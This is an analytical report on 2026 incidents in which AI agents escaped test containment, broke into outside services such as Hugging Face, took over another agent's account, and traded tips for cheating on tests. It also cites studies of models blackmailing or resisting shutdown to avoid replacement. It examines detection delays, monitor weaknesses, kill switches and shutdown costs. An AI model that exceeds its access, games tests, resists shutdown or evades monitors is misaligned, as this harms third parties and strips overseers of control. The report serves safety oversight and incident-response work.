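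Evidence that agents seek lasting power is much weaker. Agents do acquire access and resources while carrying out tasks. During the Anthropic test, Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money because it needed a phone number to register an account. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list cases under "power-seeking", including an agent that took over another agent's account after its operator had revoked the first agent's access to a chat service. Another case rests on an AI system's admission, when its user confronted it, that its advice had a "control bias". Models often agree with whatever a user suggests, so that admission is weak evidence.

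The experiments come closer to showing an interest in survival for its own sake. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though nothing else threatened their goal. Palisade later reported that models resisted shutdown more often when told that they would never run again. Both results come from artificial situations, and Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading too much into results of this kind.

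We can't tell much from these incidents about whether agents would hold on to power. The runs ended when the task did or when somebody stopped them, so nobody saw whether an agent would have given up its access afterwards. A simple experiment could test this by giving an agent a task with a clear end, letting it pick up more access than it needs, and leaving it running once the work is done.

A negative result would still be less reassuring for a company like the invented one, whose operations agent has a job that never ends. An agent told to keep the systems running has a reason to hold on to its access for as long as there are systems to run, even without a wish for power.

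## Would the organisation notice in time?

An agent with access it should not have can do more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how long organisations take to notice. A useful measure is the time from an agent's first known unsanctioned action to recognition, the day the organisation running it understood that something serious had happened.

### From first action to recognition

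Two incidents came to light later than the others. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used a largely dormant programming wiki for roughly two months to swap tips for cheating on tests. Anthropic found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, after gathering records for METR.

| Incident | First known unsanctioned action | Recognition | Delay | Who noticed first | Signal |
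|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, whole sequence | 8 May | 20 July | 73 days | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | Agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in alone | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | The victim | Hugging Face's detection system |
| OpenAI, German wiki | | | | Bystanders, by 19 June | Pages full of agents' notes |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August or later | At least 6 months | Anthropic, apparently | Records gathered for METR |
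| Anthropic, earliest of the three disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About 3 months | Anthropic | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| UK AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | A bystander, probably | Malicious code offered to a public project |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | | | | | |

How long OpenAI took to notice depends on which event the count starts from. On 8 May, an agent in training tried and failed to get past its limits. The break-in at Hugging Face began two months later. Hugging Face had shut the intruders out by 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that they were its own agents.

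Outsiders were better at noticing an attack than at working out who was behind it. In the AISI case, a member of the public called the agent's code malware. The agent replied, so it was still running, which means the warning came before AISI stopped the runs and probably before AISI knew anything was wrong. AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The public registry's security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package, but Anthropic learned of it only from its July review. By the end of July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had detected the intrusion.

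The Meta row is blank because the company has given no dates. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) after a press report. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company was still establishing the facts in early August.

### Three kinds of delay

An organisation can be slow to recognise an incident because nothing recorded what the agent did, because nobody read the record, or because somebody read it and did not see that it was serious. The organisation needs more logging if records are missing and more review if they go unread. If staff misjudge what they read, it needs rules, set in advance, about what counts as serious.

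OpenAI mostly failed to see how serious the signs were. There is no evidence that anyone at the company noticed the agents' behaviour in the first 18 days or so after 8 May. The other 55 days, three quarters of the total, came after a team had seen the messages. During that time, staff also investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July. The company therefore missed three chances to understand what was going on before the break-in.

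Anthropic's records had contained the evidence for months, but they went unread until it began its review on 23 July. It found suspicious runs that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The January incident took longer to find because the first search missed the relevant set of records.

Anthropic was then slow to understand what it had found. In July it had blamed operations more than alignment, but in a later assessment it concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, and called this misalignment. The case of the research model that stopped its attack also became less reassuring, because the model usually carried on attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same record.

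AISI's delay was the same kind as Anthropic's but much shorter. AISI had the agents' transcripts but was not monitoring the test as it ran. Staff began reading the transcripts within minutes of the alert and ended every run within an hour.

The Meta case is probably similar to these two. According to The News, Irregular, the contractor involved in both companies' tests, called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. Unread records are therefore the most likely explanation, though Meta's statements in August neither confirm this nor rule it out.

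It is harder to tell how quickly OpenAI noticed the activity on the German wiki, because the company has not said when it learned of it. Willison dates the end of nearly all the activity to 22 June. The Nightingale collective, the outside researchers who uncovered the case, found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had found out. If they are right, OpenAI noticed in June, and the delay until September was in telling the public rather than in detecting the activity.

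None of these delays clearly came from a missing record, though an incident that left no record would probably not be in the table.

### OpenAI's claim about its product safeguards

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. The claim covers three safeguards with different purposes.

OpenAI found that the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the agents' output on ExploitGym. But ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so the filters would probably also flag an agent that is doing what the test asks. The product's standing instructions and surrounding software make attacks on infrastructure rarer, but they would not help anyone notice an attack that happened anyway.

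Only the third safeguard, automatic review, directly affects whether the organisation would notice. A second model checks any action that needs extra permission before the agent carries it out. If the action is risky, the model blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI replayed a set of the agents' records from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

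OpenAI ran this replay itself and calls the results preliminary. Its report does not give the number of records or how often the reviewer flags harmless actions. The false alarm rate matters at OpenAI's scale. If 20,000 agents each took 500 actions that needed review, a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim because confirming OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their work and they had not seen it before publication.

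The replay also does not show how well OpenAI can monitor its internal research systems. A product can ask its user about a doubtful action, but a test with tens of thousands of agents has no user watching each one. Someone on call would have to act on the flags, which did not happen on 27 June. The claim is therefore reasonable evidence that a customer running similar agents would have had some warning, but weak evidence that OpenAI would have.

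Anthropic made a similar claim in July and later tested it. The filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it had disclosed by then, and the automatic review in its coding product would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests itself too, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

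### Deciding in advance what is serious

A list of warning signs can help staff recognise a serious incident, the step on which OpenAI lost most of its time. IST's seven indicators, which run from scheming to gradual drift in a model's behaviour, are the most developed public list. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or live use. A company therefore cannot treat a sign as an emergency just because it has appeared, and needs something like IST's warning levels to judge how urgent it is.

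Some signs also take more work to observe than others. An agent that acquires access without permission may leave traces in network and login records, which companies usually keep anyway. To find deception, someone has to compare what an agent reported with what it did. Drift shows up only if the company repeats the same tests on successive versions over months.

On 27 June OpenAI's responders could see agents using a shared service to reach other systems, which was evidence of the easiest sign to observe. They seem to have had no rule for responding to it. OpenAI is now writing one. Attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumvention of another company's security will trigger escalation, at a level that depends on severity.

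OpenAI has also changed what happens when staff are unsure whether an alert is real. If the monitors page the safety, security and research teams, and the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. This may matter more than any improvement in the monitors, but the rule will last only if researchers tolerate the interruptions.

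### What monitoring covers and costs

Live monitoring is meant to catch an action in time to limit the harm. Reviewing records afterwards can reveal what nobody noticed at the time and show how far an incident spread. Anthropic relied on such a review in July. By then it was too late to protect the victims, but Anthropic could still warn those it was able to reach.

Coverage has grown quickly since then. OpenAI used to focus its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding, and now aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. Anthropic extended its search from about 141,000 records to roughly 481 million. A simple first scan flagged 9.2 million records (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

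Closer reading is expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing to study about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. At that price, studying the 9.2 million records would cost about $2.8 billion. This estimate is rough, because their transcripts were unusually long and the $400,000 also covered experiments, but it shows why companies scan everything cheaply and study only a small part in depth. Live monitoring also requires paying staff to be on call at night, and false alarms interrupt research.

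### What outsiders can detect

In June 2026, before any of the summer's disclosures, Bollinger and colleagues asked whether people outside AI companies could detect a loss of control from public sources. They listed 12 observable traces and rated each for feasibility and value. They rated two high on both. One is transcripts that users publish, which CLTR already collects. The other is output disproportionate to the task, such as when an agent does far more than anyone asked or uses the skills of a state intelligence service for something trivial.

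The interviewees had most confidence in detecting an agent through unexpected traffic to large computing providers. An agent that runs on one of the most capable models has to send its requests to one of a few such providers, so this traffic could reveal it. The public cannot easily see the traffic. The providers can, but they are not the organisations that currently watch for AI safety risks.

The German wiki was an unplanned test of these ideas. The Nightingale researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Their findings became public about ten weeks after the activity had largely stopped. But within hours, an independent researcher had set his own AI agent to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Volunteers soon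 found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

Most of those finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the evidence has not been independently confirmed. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually could not tell which company was running them. They also lacked the agents' instructions and the company's internal records, so they could not establish what the agents were allowed to do or when staff found out. Fortune (2026) reports that these agents, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face, were authorised to use the web. The way they used it was unsanctioned, but an outsider can only infer that from the posts.

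Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public sources cannot reveal a loss of control in real time, or with high confidence on their own. That seems right, and public sources are even less useful for events that stay inside one organisation. The invented company could lose its payroll records without leaving any public trace. Outside detection is most useful as a check on whether companies disclose incidents, because a company that expects volunteers to find its agents' posts has less to gain from staying silent.

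### Has detection kept up?

Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (IST, December 2026) that AI companies moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Anthropic took six months or more to find its January incident, which fits this view. So does OpenAI's finding, reported by Nolan, that its model Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

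The delays in the table fall from at least six months for an incident in January to three days for one in late July. This doesn't necessarily count against Verma, because the delays could fall even if detection had not improved. The later incidents had less time to go unnoticed. If agents did something in late July that takes as long to find as the January break-in, nobody will know until the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

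Detection at Anthropic and OpenAI has probably improved a good deal since the spring. Anthropic has searched thousands of times as many records as it did in July, and it reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, but when another of its agents reached the internet in September, the company stopped it in two and a half hours. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, however, and much of it concerns behaviour they already knew to look for.

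Containment may not be as far ahead as Verma's contrast suggests. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) quotes researchers who said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

Companies could answer more of this question by measuring detection directly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US agencies, lists validating monitors as a separate practice from running them. A company could plant harmless simulated incidents in its agents' ordinary work, without warning the staff on call, and record how long the staff took to recognise each one. If it published the typical delay every quarter, along with the share of agent activity it monitors, outsiders could see whether detection was keeping up as the models improved.

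## Could the organisation regain control?

After an organisation recognises an incident, it still has to stop the agent and keep it from starting again. OpenAI and AISI stopped their agents once they decided to, and Anthropic's test runs had ended before the company noticed what had happened in them. A lasting loss of control would require several things that these incidents lacked.

### What a system needs to keep running

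To operate against its owner's wishes, an AI system would need computing power that the owner could not switch off, access to other systems, and money to pay for services. The people able to take these things away would also have to fail to do so.

| Requirement | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computing power outside the owner's control | No company reported this in the summer's incidents |
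| Access to other systems | Agents gained it repeatedly, at several companies |
| Money | One Claude model tried to get some during a test |
| Defenders who fail to act | OpenAI let a test continue on 27 June and took over five hours to begin stopping another on 19 July |

The agents were good at gaining access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports compromised accounts on four services in the Hugging Face attack alone. On 9 July one agent also took control of part of an outside customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform. OpenAI says this gave the agent a base for later attacks.

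The agent could run commands from that base, but the model choosing the commands still ran on OpenAI's computers, so ending the run left nothing to direct the base. To continue after that, the agent would have needed a copy of the model's weights and computers powerful enough to run the model, somewhere OpenAI could not reach.

Money may matter less than it first appears, because a system that runs on stolen computing power does not pay for it. However, the person or organisation billed for that power may notice the charges.

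The owner's one advantage is that the system needs all four things at once, so the owner has to remove only one. Each extra copy reduces that advantage, because if the system has spread to ten places, shutting down nine of them may achieve very little.

### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher's framework for managing incidents is based on the 2026 definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Responders need a plan for cases where control can still be regained, but no response will help where it can't, so the useful work has to happen beforehand. For example, giving people a physical means of shutting down energy infrastructure quickly could make regaining control costly rather than impossible.

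The framework divides the recoverable cases by cause. In an adversarial incident, a system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to the response, so responders need a planned series of increasingly drastic measures. An accidental incident, such as a group of agents interacting too fast for people to follow, stops once somebody disconnects the agents from each other. For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock market.

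The measures fall into three classes by severity. A single company could carry out most of the mildest class, which includes isolating particular machines and installing automatic kill switches. Only governments could order the shutdowns in the more severe classes, which involve national networks and, at the extreme, power supplies.

Responders first contain the system by cutting it off from what it needs. They must neutralise the threat before relaxing the containment, or the incident can start again. OpenAI's July repair is a small example. After the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail, staff blocked a known route and removed exposed credentials. They then restarted the tests with the persistent model still in use, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. The company quarantined that model's weights only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

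Gruetzemacher designed the framework for catastrophes, so none of the 2026 incidents is serious enough to fall under it. The framework also leaves out detection and verification, although responders may not know in the first hour which kind of incident they have. OpenAI's agents would have been hard to classify. They coordinated in ways nobody had planned, which suggests an accident, but they also found new routes after staff closed the old ones. A company would probably do best to assume that a system will adapt until there is evidence that it won't.

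Delay can also move an incident from one category to the next. An agent that is easy to stop on one machine becomes extremely difficult to stop once it is running on thousands. If it has a copy that nobody can find, regaining control may be impossible.

### The first hours and days

Gruetzemacher summarises several proposals that RAND published in 2025. Somani and colleagues emphasise organisational readiness and coordination among the many parties to a response. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and focus on the institutions and rules that must exist first.

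Two other RAND studies deal with more extreme systems. In one, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose security based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get round. They aim to leave such a system with only methods that are more likely to fail or attract attention, such as persuading people. In the other, Vermeer analyses last resorts, including shutting down the internet.

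Most of this is advice for governments as well as companies. For a single company, it would amount to roughly the following:

| When | Following Gruetzemacher's framework | Following RAND's emphasis on readiness and coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Install automatic cut-offs and practise resetting them | Name the people who can order a halt; keep contacts at suppliers, other companies and government agencies |
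| First hours | Cut the system off from computing power and networks | Reach a person with authority; warn every organisation the system has entered |
| Following days | Find any copies and stolen credentials; deal with the model before restarting | Share findings with those organisations and check that they have recovered |

The right-hand column covers work that companies may neglect once their own systems are safe. The health technology company Paubox reports that about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure needed rebuilding, so the victim still had a lot of work to do after the last agent stopped.

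### OpenAI's September pause

A company can stop expensive work when it has a reason to. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns.

One reason was that OpenAI could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The policy commits the company to halting development at that point until it has specified good enough safeguards, though Fortune notes that this commitment is voluntary.

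OpenAI paused again after an agent reached the internet on 20 September. The agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web for a search task in training, but it found a gap in the restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, however, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, TechSpot reports.

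Nearly 90% of the delay therefore came after a person had acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts applied here, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. Perhaps they assumed the automatic shutdown had worked.

OpenAI's next decisions were more reassuring. Its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company responded by stopping the failed run and pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI investigated the cause during the pause and added blocks in two independent layers. The company also abandoned the affected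 run and planned to start a new one with more alignment training.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI can interrupt its own research for 11 days, but weaker evidence that it could interrupt its products, because it kept ChatGPT and its service for software developers running throughout. The agent had also made no known attempt to resist being stopped.

### A halt within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI described Control Room, a faster way to stop its research systems. An agent needs the model to produce each new action, so the software running the agent must keep sending requests to the computers that run the model. These computers check whether the job is still authorised before they respond. If a person or an automatic monitor has ordered a halt, they reject the request and the model produces nothing more.

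OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the delay between the decision and the end of the model's output at no more than 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay, which arises because the computers briefly store the results of earlier authorisation checks.

The halt takes effect where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having built an off switch into their program. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it is working again, so an agent that disabled Control Room would stop itself. The agent might still try to keep its authorisation valid, so the company has to protect the authorisation records as well as the switch.

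The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Control Room system covers all research jobs using the company's most advanced models and is being extended to other research. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model offline.

Control Room would probably have helped in September, when the automatic shutdown failed. It would have done less on 19 July, when the long delay came before anyone tried to stop the tests. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop a job. OpenAI says it now reduces the need for that decision by automatically stopping any research job in which its monitors detect an internet connection. Other kinds of misbehaviour are harder to recognise automatically, and people may soon switch off a trigger that stops too much legitimate work.

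### What a halt does not undo

Cutting off a model's output does not undo what the agent has already done. A program it started on another company's server may keep running, and a stolen password works until somebody cancels it. During the July incident, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public collection. OpenAI could stop those agents, but it could not recall copies that other people might have downloaded.

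A copy of the model itself would be a much more serious problem. Control Room determines whether OpenAI's research computers will run a job, so it could not stop a copy running elsewhere. Being able to shut a model down therefore depends partly on protecting its weights. After July, OpenAI tightened access to its weights for this and other security reasons.

Instructions can also outlast the agent that wrote them. In simulations, OpenAI has demonstrated hidden instructions that each affected agent passes on to the next. The company saw no effect outside the simulations. If such instructions spread in real use, stopping the first agent would not be enough, and some of the other affected agents might belong to companies that had never heard of the incident.

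### AISI's simulated networks

The best evidence that a future agent could be hard to stop comes from tests of hacking ability. AISI builds simulated networks to test whether a model, given initial access, can carry out a whole cyberattack on its own.

One of these tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and in AISI's testing it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

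The simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-defended real one. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off an alert carries no penalty for the model. The lack of defenders matters most for regaining control, because a real company would change passwords and disconnect machines while the agent worked. But many of the organisations that agents entered in 2026 did not notice at the time, so they had no active defence either.

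AISI gave the model the task of attacking the network, and it succeeded in three attempts. This is evidence of the model's capability, but it gives no reason to expect that the model would attack without being asked. To learn about intent, researchers would have to see what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack anything, or when attacking would help it avoid a shutdown.

On the first of these, AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks through the outside software a target depends on (its software supply chain) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is evidence that the model has a greater tendency to act without authorisation, but not that it would try to keep itself running.

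These models still have limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of "Hard" challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 17%. Neither solved any "Elite" challenges.

OpenAI has also run planned tests in which its strongest models tried to break its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. A company that works with such models should not rely on its network to contain one that resists, and it will have less time to decide how to respond.

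### The cost of switching off

Even a perfect off switch is useful only if somebody is willing to use it. Suppose that the invented company produces £1 million of work a day. If it switches off its agents, it loses the part of their work that staff cannot do by hand, for as long as the safety checks take:

cost = £1 million × agents' share of the work × part staff cannot do by hand × days switched off

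Suppose a manager sees a warning that might be false, a real incident would cost £10 million, and switching off the AI system would prevent all of that loss. On cost alone, the manager should switch it off if the chance that the warning is real, multiplied by £10 million, exceeds the cost of switching it off.

| | Agents' share of the work | Part staff cannot do by hand | Days off | Cost of switching off | Chance needed to justify it |
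|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 20% | 2 | £40,000 | 0.4% |
| Year 2 | 40% | 50% | 5 | £1 million | 10% |
| Year 3 | 80% | 90% | 10 | £7.2 million | 72% |

The agents' share of the work grows eightfold, but the cost of switching them off grows 180-fold because staff also lose the ability to do the work and there is more to check before restarting. In year 1 the manager should act on almost any warning, but by year 3 it can make financial sense to wait until a warning is probably true. A rule like OpenAI's, which requires a pause unless staff can show that an alert is false, would then be very expensive to follow.

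The potential harm may also grow, since agents that do more work usually have more access. If a real incident in year 3 would cost £100 million, a 7% chance of one would be enough to justify switching off. But some of the harm may fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face. If the company would bear only £5 million of the original £10 million, switching off in year 3 would cost it more than the incident, even if the warning were certain to be real. This is a reason to make companies pay for the damage their agents do to others, or to give someone outside the company the power to order a halt.

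The company can also keep down the cost of switching the agents off. If staff practised enough to do half of the agents' work by hand, switching off in year 3 would cost £4 million. If the company could also finish its checks in two days, the cost would fall to £800,000, and an 8% chance would justify switching off. The cost would fall further if the company could stop one kind of work without stopping the rest.

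OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research from the new security requirements, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If it came to distrust the models doing this work during an incident, switching them off would remove much of its defence. It would have to keep enough people and simpler tools ready to protect the network without them.
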